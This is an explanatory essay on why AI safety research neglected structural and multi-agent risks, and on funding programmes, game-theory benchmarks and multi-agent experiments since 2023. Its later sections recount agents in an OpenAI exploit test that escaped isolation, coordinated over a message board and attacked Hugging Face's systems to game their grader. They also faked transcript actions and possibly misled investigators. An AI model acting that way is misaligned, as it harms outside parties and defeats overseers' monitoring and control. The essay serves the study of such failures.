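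One of their premises, that structural harms develop slowly enough for people to have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them, is questionable. It is part of the fuller version of their definition, but they also thought AI might speed up its own development so much that people would have very little time to react. If AI squeezed decades of economic change into a few years, parliaments would have only those years to respond. Critch's flash war fits their short definition of structural risk but not the fuller one, because it would be over too quickly.

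### A problem with a score

A problem's tractability is how much progress a given amount of work is likely to bring. A team that wants a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests can write 1,000 such requests, count how many the chatbot answers, change the training and count again. Researchers trying to reduce competitive pressure between companies have nothing comparable to measure.

Shah and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this difference. Misalignment comes from the model and its training, so in principle researchers can find it by examining the model. To assess a structural risk, they also have to examine the setting in which people use the model. But the same is true of misuse, which the paper does cover. A developer's ability to address the problem alone, for example by blocking dangerous requests, seems to have mattered more.

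A well-defined problem can shape a whole field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with turning the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda of five defined problems. The production web was harder to present as a defined problem. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch said he didn't know how to answer people who could not make sense of a problem until they saw a proposed solution, since bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. He did suggest that computer scientists start with the fast versions of his stories, where software makes most of the decisions. They could specify exactly what happens, then let people carry out some of the steps more slowly and see what changes.

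A more basic objection is that looking for solvable problems is itself the mistake. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticizes treating safety as a problem that better technology can solve once and for all. It recommends continual effort and repair, and lists hazards such as a permanent culture of rushing, misaligned incentives and standards that are easy to game. Researchers who want problems they can finish solving will tend to pass over these hazards.

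If a lack of experiments held researchers back, work on these risks should have grown once AI agents built on language models made experiments easier to run. There are signs that it did for interactions among AI systems. Researchers can now give several copies of an existing model a shared task instead of training agents from scratch in toy games. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that good behaviour trained into individual Claude models did not automatically carry over to teams of the same model, seemingly in part because responsibility was spread across the team. Appointing one member as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety document helped restore the behaviour. The study covers only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents might behave differently. Appointing a safety lead resembles the advice in *Unsafe at any AUC* that companies should create dedicated senior safety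 roles, so some questions about organizations can be tested in experiments with AI teams.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites a 2025 paper on the security of interacting AI agents. A few examples can't show that such work grew faster than the rest of the field, but they fit the prediction. What they leave out also fits, because cheap language models let researchers study small teams of agents but offer no comparable way to test what happens to a government that no longer needs its taxpayers. Tractability therefore explains the recent pattern fairly well, though mainly for multi-agent risk.

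### Did governance researchers take the other half?

Engineers could reasonably ignore structural risks if other people were working on them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers technical research and explicitly excludes policy research, though it emphasizes that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. An engineer who reads it might assume that policy researchers are handling the rest.

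If labour was divided in this way, governance researchers should have studied structural risks and passed technical questions back to the engineers. They did study some of these risks, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work shows. But in 2020, Shah estimated that effective altruists, who have strongly influenced AI safety, were putting perhaps 10 to 100 times as much effort into intent alignment as into governance and problems with many people and many AIs. He thought the gap was even larger among people with technical skills.

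Few technical questions seem to have come back to AI researchers from the people studying structural risks. In 2021, Critch complained that researchers who thought technically about existential risk from AI hardly overlapped with researchers who thought technically about processes like the one behind the production web. The second group was large and growing, since it included people who train many AI agents together and watch alliances or overuse of shared resources emerge, but most of them were not working on existential risk. People in the humanities and social sciences were discovering and promoting most of the ideas about processes like the production web's, and few people were asking how to build AI differently as a result.

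Critch named one important exception, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", a 2020 paper by Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers. Dafoe directed a governance centre at the time, so the paper fits a division of labour in which governance researchers bring technical questions to engineers. But his co-authors had backgrounds in training many agents together, and Critch pointed out that one of them, Joel Leibo, was not on DeepMind's safety team. When Dafoe and many of DeepMind's safety researchers wrote a paper together five years later, they left structural risk for future work.

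Shah and colleagues argued that alignment research can also help governments regulate AI. If developers can align a model with any target they choose, governments can require models to follow rules that are too vague to write as code.

Some of the missing work may also exist under other names. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought multi-agent systems were more a catalyst for other risks than a risk in themselves. On that view, controls on individual AI systems could limit a cyberattack by many agents, and researchers might reasonably call that work security. That view is more plausible for attacks than for the production web. The two halves existed, but they were badly matched and had little contact.

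### One more researcher

In 2020 Shah made the most explicit argument about where an extra researcher with technical computing skills would help most, comparing intent alignment with structural risks. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed intent alignment at about 10%, assuming that people concerned about the long-term future did nothing to prevent it. He was inclined to give structural risks a similar figure. Far fewer people worked on structural risks, which was a reason to choose them. But he thought alignment was more tractable, because it is a single technical problem, while governance needs many kinds of expertise and involves much more uncertainty.

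A simple formula shows how much work that last judgement has to do. If every doubling of the number of researchers reduces a risk by the same amount, the value of one more person is proportional to

risk × tractability / number of people already working on it

If the two risks are equal and alignment has 10 to 100 times as many people, alignment must be at least 10 to 100 times as tractable to be the better choice. This calculation may undervalue alignment, since the first people in a new field often achieve little until they have built methods and expertise that others can use. Shah did not calculate this way. He was quite unsure which area to recommend to technical people, but much more inclined to recommend governance to generalists. When he read about the production web the following year, he leaned towards alignment for technical research, but thought a person's interest in the topic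 mattered more.

Shah and Critch disagreed about what would happen without the extra researcher. Critch expected companies to align AI with its users because they need products that work, but he thought nobody was responsible for preventing harms that many parties cause together. His example was a patient who gets a huge medical bill because nobody filled in the right forms. The patient, the doctor's office and others can all share the blame, so the problem persists. Shah's 10% came largely from the possibility that companies would not solve alignment well enough or soon enough. Critch's co-author Krueger also doubted that commercial incentives would be sufficient.

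Shah was also more confident in existing institutions. He pointed out that American institutions provide water and electricity and have avoided nuclear war. He conceded that climate change was evidence against his view, and that his optimism depended on AI not causing a huge, sudden jump in ability. He also thought people had mostly solved problems of this kind through governance and regulation, with little help from technical research, whereas Critch expected technical work to be more useful.

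Dafoe questioned whether alignment should always come first. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he imagined AI that is only 90% aligned and becomes untrustworthy beyond a certain scale. If the world's powers could coordinate, they could use it only where it was safe. With perfect alignment but no coordination, rival states could still use loyal AI against each other. Researchers could ignore this problem if very capable AIs cooperated well enough to solve it. Dafoe saw reasons to doubt that they would, because people share a biology and much of their culture, which helps them read one another, while an AI may have unfamiliar goals or a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour.

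If researchers generally chose topics by marginal value, they should have moved towards structural risks as alignment became more crowded, but there is little sign that they did. In 2021, Critch wrote that almost everyone worried about existential risk would work on alignment and almost nobody on coordination, and the DeepMind paper four years later kept alignment and misuse as its priorities. Marginal value does explain some individual choices, since Critch thought extinction was much more likely to come from many interacting systems and chose his work accordingly. But few people published estimates as explicit as Shah's, and Shah later said Critch had convinced him that knowing which area was better was not very important.

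### Who pays?

Dafoe made a similar point to Critch's about incentives. He said companies already have a strong reason to fund safety and alignment work, because AI assistants that are not safe and aligned will not be good products. People worried about AGI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of preference learning behind ChatGPT. He guessed that without them, the market might have produced something similar about two years later. He still favoured investing in alignment, but wanted researchers to look for the parts that companies would not do in time, such as preparing for AI that hides its real aims.

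Structural harms mostly fall on people who don't pay for the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and gradual disempowerment would be all three. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, blames similar pressures for the neglect of those risks. It adds that companies prioritize risks that regulations cover, that some threats are easier to identify than others, and that industry influences academic research through its money, computing power and hiring. It acknowledges that this list rests heavily on its authors' own perception.

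If incentives shaped what company researchers studied, we would expect them to focus on harms that would put off customers, and to turn to groups of agents once those became useful products. Counts of company papers fit the first prediction, since they found almost nothing on multi-agent safety before mid-2024. *Aligning AI Teams*, which Anthropic's fellowship programme supported, fits the second because it studied teams of the company's own models. But the same products also made multi-agent experiments easier to run, so researchers choosing tractable problems would have made the same shift.

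Research on price-fixing could help separate the two explanations. Researchers can simulate AI agents that fix prices as cheaply as agents that work together on a task, but the companies using price-fixing agents would profit while their customers paid higher prices. If research on teamwork grew much faster than research on cartels, that would suggest that incentives matter as well as cost.

In the early years, MIRI's researchers concentrated on a single system, largely because they expected a fast takeoff. Commercial incentives can't explain this focus, since MIRI was not selling AI products.

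## What have institutions done since 2023 to widen the agenda?

A charity provided much of the early money for research on how AI systems interact. In "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020), Dafoe and his co-authors had proposed making cooperation a research field of its own. They divided the ability to cooperate into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as shared rules. They also warned that agents with these abilities could cooperate against everyone else.

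The Cooperative AI Foundation, which has funded this kind of research since 2021, has a $15 million commitment from the nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page, Macroscopic gave away about $30 million in 2025 across all its causes, which include preventing misuse and improving the welfare of AI systems. Macroscopic has also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, so two of the main groups working on conflict between AIs have shared a donor.

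By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 grants, worth about $3.1 million once converted to dollars. The smallest, £10,000, was for a project on steering how an opponent learns. The largest, $500,000, was for Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies the game theory of cooperation between machines. Another grant paid for a contest in which AI agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, which separately trained agents had often failed to do in the Center on Long-Term Risk's experiment. The contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes. None of the 12 projects is about people losing influence as AI replaces their work.

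The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports doctoral students through its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, which offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing but does not cover tuition or living costs.

### A list of ways agents can fail together

In February 2025 the foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Forty-four people wrote it, including Clifton, Oesterheld, Conitzer, Kulveit and Leibo, who had worked on multi-agent problems for years. The report said that people had systematically underestimated and understudied these risks, and gave two reasons, neither of which involves a superintelligent maximizer. Groups of advanced agents were still rare or confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses, and nobody had yet solved the simpler problem of making a single agent safe.

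Hammond and colleagues sorted failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in each other's way, as when two self-driving cars meet on a narrow street and swerve to the same side. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like the two agents that overfished. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, like FairBots that keep prices high.

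They also described seven conditions that can lead to these failures. The examples in this table are invented, but each fits a type of case that they list:

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Two agents hide the prices their owners would accept, and a deal that suits both owners falls through |
| Network effects | One agent misreads a delivery date, and dozens of others copy the mistake |
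| Selection pressures | Customers keep the negotiating agents that bluff best, so bluffing spreads |
| Destabilising dynamics | Trading agents sell because other agents are selling |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents would both gain from a trade, but neither will pay first |
| Emergent agency | One agent finds flaws in software and another writes code, and together they can break into a bank |
| Multi-agent security | A thousand agents guess passwords, each too slowly to set off an alarm |

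Hammond and colleagues also warned that errors that are acceptable in a single agent could compound across a network of agents, as the misreadings did in Alexander's long chain of companies.

Other researchers have adopted the list. *The AI risk repository* (2024) now has a category for multi-agent risks with the same failure modes and risk factors. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 safety tests for AI agents and made multi-agent risk one of their ten categories. They also warned that tests often examine risks less deeply than the number of risks covered suggests.

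In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) pointed out that listing a failure such as herding doesn't explain its cause. Agents might copy each other because they can see each other's choices, because they choose one after another, or because the group is large. The paper proposes that researchers specify the rules of interaction, run the agents, see whether the harm appears, and then change one rule at a time. This method is attractive because engineers can often change those rules more easily than they can change human society.

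### General intelligence without a general agent

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that a group of agents might together become an AGI. They illustrated it with a financial report that no single agent in the group could have produced. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results.

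Their economic argument is that the best model is too expensive for most tasks. Suppose the best model costs $2 a task, a specialised one costs 10 cents, and only 50 of a company's 1,000 tasks need the best model. Using the best model for everything costs $2,000, while sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it costs $195. Companies therefore have a reason to build networks of different agents, with software that assigns tasks to them, even if nobody is trying to create general intelligence.

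How quickly this happens depends partly on how easily agents can connect. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents to use outside tools and each other's skills. Tomašev and colleagues thought the network would stay sparse if connecting agents remained expensive, but could grow faster than its safeguards if the cost fell to almost nothing. A better program for assigning tasks could also suddenly increase what the whole network can do. So a fast takeoff could be spread across several models and companies.

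It might also be hard to notice, because a company can test a new model before releasing it, but nobody would be responsible for testing a network that belongs to many companies. Tomašev and colleagues suggested tracking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. They also suggested watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

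The hypothesis is weaker if one model can soon do nearly everything. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. METR, which measures this, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could, about half the time, complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours. The argument about cost still holds, because a company would save money by giving easy tasks to cheaper agents. But the network would then be less likely to reach general intelligence before any single model does.

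"Distributional AGI Safety", a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes four layers of protection: the design of the market in which agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. For example, if each layer missed 10% of dangerous events and the misses were independent, only 0.01% would get past all four. If all four missed the same events, 10% would.

The market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and people would check what agents produce before it affected anything outside. These checks would slow agents down, so a company that skipped them could work faster than its rivals. The safeguard would therefore face the same competitive pressure that drives Critch's production web.

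### What the money pays for

In June 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners, including the Cooperative AI Foundation, offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of agents. Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, which is close to what critics say about the field. The money is for realistic test environments, the study of how networks of agents fail or gain new abilities, secure ways for agents to identify themselves and make commitments, and monitoring after release.

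The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers grants of up to $1 million, or up to $300,000 in the smaller tier. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to choose the winners in the autumn. The foundation expects market forces to deal with some of the problems and wants to fund work on those that "fall through the gaps". Critch had made much the same argument for working on coordination.

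The UK government's AI Security Institute has awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, chosen from more than 300 applications, to protect the institutions and infrastructure that use AI (*20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*). Recipients are studying the use of AI agents in courts, the loss of workers' skills, disinformation during emergencies, and ways to investigate accidents. Three of the 20 project titles are clearly about agents that compete or cooperate, including one on telecommunications networks.

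The other programme, *Scaling Trust*, is much larger. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, and has nearly £50 million for technology that lets AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. The plans include a physical arena where agents will run organizations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products.

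A direct comparison with alignment is possible because the institute that made the systemic safety grants also funds alignment research. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reported the first awards of its Alignment Project. These are the published sums:

| Programme | Subject | Total | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation, to December 2024 | Cooperation among AI systems | About $3.1 million | 12 |
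| UK systemic safety grants | Institutions and infrastructure | Up to £4 million | 20 |
| Multi-agent fund of 2026 | Large groups of agents | Up to $10 million | Not yet announced |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | Secure coordination among agents | Nearly £50 million | Still open |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | Alignment | £27 million | 60 |

The institute gave at least 6.75 times as much to alignment as to systemic safety. The average alignment grant was £450,000, more than twice the maximum systemic grant. The three systemic projects on interacting agents received at most £600,000 in total, a third more than one average alignment grant.

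Critch rated research on training many agents low because it would make it easier for companies to replace people with fleets of agents. ARIA's programme reverses this ranking if it counts as safety research. Secure contracts between agents could prevent fraud and some kinds of conflict, but they would also make it easier to replace people. The programme, funded with nearly £50 million, could therefore reduce some multi-agent risks while making gradual disempowerment more likely.

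AI companies also have a joint fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund gave 11 recipients more than $5 million, and at least one of them is working on the oversight of networks of agents. Others are working on risks from biological weapons and on detecting AI systems that scheme against their users.

### What official agendas mean by "systemic"

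Governments now routinely discuss systemic risk, but they often mean something narrower than structural risk. The European Union's AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and the large-scale damage those abilities could do. One model could therefore create a systemic risk by itself, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They should also consider whether a model tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. This goes further than most company frameworks, though it treats a risk that arises between systems as a tendency of one system.

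The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives systemic risks their own category beside malicious use and malfunctions. The January 2025 edition covered six of them, including market concentration, which could leave society dependent on a few AI companies. The 2026 edition covered only effects on jobs and on human autonomy, which includes people's ability to make their own judgements. The shorter list is not clearly a retreat, because autonomy is much closer to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues than copyright, one of the subjects that the later edition dropped.

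In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They kept the three areas chosen in 2025 (assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release) and added a fourth, the resilience of society, because incidents were increasing despite efforts to prevent them. Resilience here mainly means monitoring AI systems, responding to incidents and strengthening defences. It does not include reducing the pressure on companies and governments to replace people with AI.

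A companion report from the same meeting gives ten principles for managing AI agents. One is multi-agent stability, which means preventing errors from spreading and growing through shared components and feedback loops. The contributors called the governance of many agents a pressing challenge and said the methods were still immature. They left wider effects on society out of the report.

Much of the work on gradual loss of human influence has come from a smaller group, Alignment of Complex Systems at Charles University in Prague, which Kulveit leads. In July 2025 he and others held a workshop in Vancouver on whether any good long-term arrangement is possible for a civilization with AGI. Another, in San Diego that December, covered economics, culture and government. Both ran alongside large machine-learning conferences, so technical researchers could easily attend. Workshops can bring economists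 and engineers together, which Critch had complained was rare, but they don't fund years of research.

### Too small, or the wrong correction?

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, December 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes research on these risks as only beginning and Hammond and colleagues' report as the closest earlier study. In one of its scenarios, trading agents on an electricity grid follow each other's decisions or quietly keep prices high. In another, agents that handle welfare produce a form of social scoring that nobody intended. The second scenario connects interaction between agents with the treatment of citizens, two subjects that most of the funding programmes handle separately.

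Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated decisions, want a different change to the agenda. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that speculation about AGI draws outsized attention and money away from present harms and from holding companies to account. They cite $336 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, for alignment-focused safety research. That is more than 100 times the Cooperative AI Foundation's listed grants. But the $336 million figure comes from a 2023 forum post, so it doesn't show how funders have divided their money since.

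Müller and Spielkamp blame the expected-value calculations that people use to choose causes. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 future lives. Its expected value is 10 million lives, so it ranks above a project that would certainly save a million people today. Someone who reasons like this will favour preventing extinction over almost everything else.

This explains why such a person might neglect discrimination or surveillance, but not why they would neglect the production web, which also ends in extinction and so counts for just as much. To explain that, Müller and Spielkamp suggest that researchers give too little weight to disasters with long, complicated causes, such as human rights abuses that weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They admit that it would take empirical research to establish how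 common this bias is.

The opposite complaint is that the new programmes draw effort away from alignment. In 2020 Shah thought one more technical researcher would probably do more good in alignment, which supports this complaint. More than 800 teams applied for the 60 grants from Britain's Alignment Project, so more money could have supported more alignment researchers. But moving the entire £4 million from systemic safety would have paid for only about nine more alignment grants of average size. And many of the people who study interacting agents are game theorists or social scientists, who might not have worked on alignment otherwise.

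## What do systems of many agents show so far?

By late 2026, researchers had tested language models in strategic situations, and hundreds of AI agents had worked together against the wishes of the company running them. Both bear on whether the neglected risks are real and whether people who test one system at a time would have noticed them.

### Games made from a list of risks

*GT-HarmBench*, the test that pairs two-player games with a catalogue of AI risks, began with 1,612 entries. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.1, to select the 604 in which several parties' choices depend on each other and match each to one or more of six classic games. GPT-5.1 then wrote and graded 1,816 scenarios, of which the researchers kept 1,535. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude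 Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended pressing ahead.

The researchers put the scenarios to 15 models and counted how often two copies of a model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. The models missed it in 39% of cases, and the results varied by game:

| Game | What makes it difficult | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 490 | 47% |
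| Chicken | Each side wants the other to back down, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation pays most, but only if both sides risk it | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both sides must pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both must pick the same option but prefer different ones | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | One choice suits everyone | 28 | 100% |

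Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best outcome 87% of the time and Qwen3 30B only 33%. More capable models were not consistently better.

An adviser that tells the minister to press ahead may be perfectly loyal, since pressing ahead serves the minister's country whatever the rival does. Critics say intent alignment leaves this kind of harm in place. But each game lasts a single move, so the researchers could question the models separately and combine the answers. Pairing different models lowered the result by only 6 points on average. Testing one model at a time on strategic situations would therefore have revealed most of the problem.

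Given only the payoffs, without the story, the models defected in about 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. They behaved like textbook maximizers mainly in this format.

The researchers also tested changes to the games on six of the models. Telling both sides that a trusted mediator had privately recommended a choice to each raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to 93%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, contracts increased mutual disasters from 6% to 38%, as models that learned the other side would give way often pressed on. The mediator existed only in the prompt, so the 93% result shows how models act when told that a mediator is trusted. Rival states would first have to find a mediator they both trust.

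### When cooperation is the harm

The score in *GT-HarmBench* adds up only the two players' payoffs, so a cartel like the one between FairBots would count as a success. Suppose two companies each sell tea and coffee, which cost them nothing to make, and the price of each product is 12 minus the number of units of it on sale. If their AI agents compete in both markets, each company sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32. If one company sells only tea and the other only coffee, each sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36. Customers then pay 50% more per unit and buy 6 units of each product instead of 8.

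Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which language-model agents divided up markets in roughly this way without being told to collude. Other work they cite suggests that forbidding collusion in the prompt may fail when collusion is profitable, while outside enforcement during the run can reduce it. They also cite evidence that a population of agents can settle on a biased convention even when no agent shows the bias on its own. This is the clearest example of something that testing a single agent would miss, though it comes from a simulation.

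There is less evidence from real markets. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, points to scandals over pricing software as real examples of unlawful behaviour by interacting agents. In a well-known American case from 2015, however, people selling posters on Amazon misused software to carry out a price-fixing agreement they had already made.

### Do better models make better partners?

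*Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the ability to work with others develops by itself as models improve, as some people expect. The study gave 41 freely downloadable Qwen and LLaMA models, released between 2023 and 2025, four ordinary tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, two tests of understanding other people's beliefs and emotions, and one test of joint planning.

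Across successive generations of Qwen models of about the same size, roughly 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), accuracy rose from 23% to 64% on the ordinary tests and from 44% to 55% on the tests of understanding others. Joint planning hardly improved, staying between 20% and 35% over most of those generations.

This is evidence against relying on general progress to produce AI systems that avoid conflict. But in the tests of planning and understanding, one model answered each question alone, so no agents interacted. The planning test had only 198 questions, from four games. The models were also much weaker than the best ones of 2026, some of which soon turned out to be very good at working together.

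### The message board

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In its technical report on what followed, OpenAI said no model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

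Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents given impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in a service they shared. On 8 July one left a message there asking for ideas. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents got into parts of the company's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to it on 20 July.

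Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the grader for their tasks worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the grader to read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them worked for days to get around this check. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the answers.

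The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others recruited volunteers for experiments likely to ruin the volunteer's own task. Some experiments showed what happened after an agent handed in its work, which a lone agent could not have learned because its run ends at that point. Coordination sometimes failed. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

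Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found one agent that recognized the attack as malicious and did not take part.

### A dangerous group or a dangerous model?

Critics of the single-agent focus can argue that the group made the harm possible. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. A lone agent makes all three about once in a billion attempts. Among 1,200 agents that can't communicate, the chance that any one of them makes all three is about one in a million. If they share every discovery, the group's chance is about 34%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a test of one agent's abilities can badly underestimate those of a connected group, and why running many copies is much less dangerous if they can't communicate.

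The group's influence also seems to have led agents to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part. METR examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. Almost all wanted information about the grader, but 25 were doing a task another agent had assigned and 21 wanted to help their peers.

The harm also spread from one model to another. OpenAI reported that, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. Testing the second model alone in a clean environment would not have revealed this.

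Defenders can answer that this was an ordinary misaligned model running in many copies. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as "primarily driven" by that model. In training, the model had earned rewards for cheating and for probing its surroundings. In May, before the board existed, an agent in a training run tried, without help from other agents, to get around its internet restrictions to finish a spreadsheet task.

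OpenAI also argued that its usual safeguards, which look at one agent's work at a time, would have caught the problem. When the company ran its software for reviewing risky actions on records of the incident, the software flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI said its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

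The company made these findings itself, when it already knew what to look for, and they depend on accurate records. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, all apparently small experiments. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Even with accurate records, an alert may not be enough. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to agents using a message board in an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that it need not stop.

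The two explanations are compatible. The willingness to cheat probably came mostly from training, and much of the group's reach came from communication. Training also helped produce the communication. OpenAI teaches its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this led some of them to improvise their own channels, which then earned them rewards. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that skill at working with others doesn't simply follow from general ability.

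The incident is still a poor match for the production web. Critch imagined AI systems that serve rival owners, but these agents all disobeyed the same company. They also didn't need anything like the treaties that theorists expect rival superintelligences to make, since nearly all of them were copies of one model.

### An experiment that could tell

Researchers could give the same tasks to two sets of agents built on the same model, with equal computing budgets, and let only one set communicate. Communication would explain most of the harm if 2% of the isolated agents and 60% of the connected ones attacked outside systems, while the model itself would explain most of it if both figures were near 60%. Researchers could then replace most of the copies with a better-behaved model to see whether a few bad agents lead the rest to attack too. They would also need to check whether monitors that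 read one record at a time can detect a harmful plan when agents split it into steps that look innocent separately.

Only OpenAI could do this with the model behind most of the attack, because it has restricted access to that model. METR was unable to run it. OpenAI has tested a different change, running its agents with the instructions and software of its public products. Their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold. This suggests that guidance to individual agents matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much contact between them mattered.

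The Decoder reported that METR wants investigations of such incidents to determine whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR's own investigation did not cover training or fixes.

### Gradual disempowerment remains untested

No experiment appears to have studied gradual disempowerment itself. The games last one move and the incident lasted days, while Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that slowly stop depending on people.

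The measurements that come closest to capturing influence track how much work people hand over to AI, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. But a company can delegate a lot of work and keep full control, so these figures are weak evidence of influence. It would be more useful to record how often people overrule the AI and whether they could still do the work without it.

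The investigation of the July incident is a small example of why people give up such checks. The records were so long that METR left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. METR thought that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they could not have done the work in six days.
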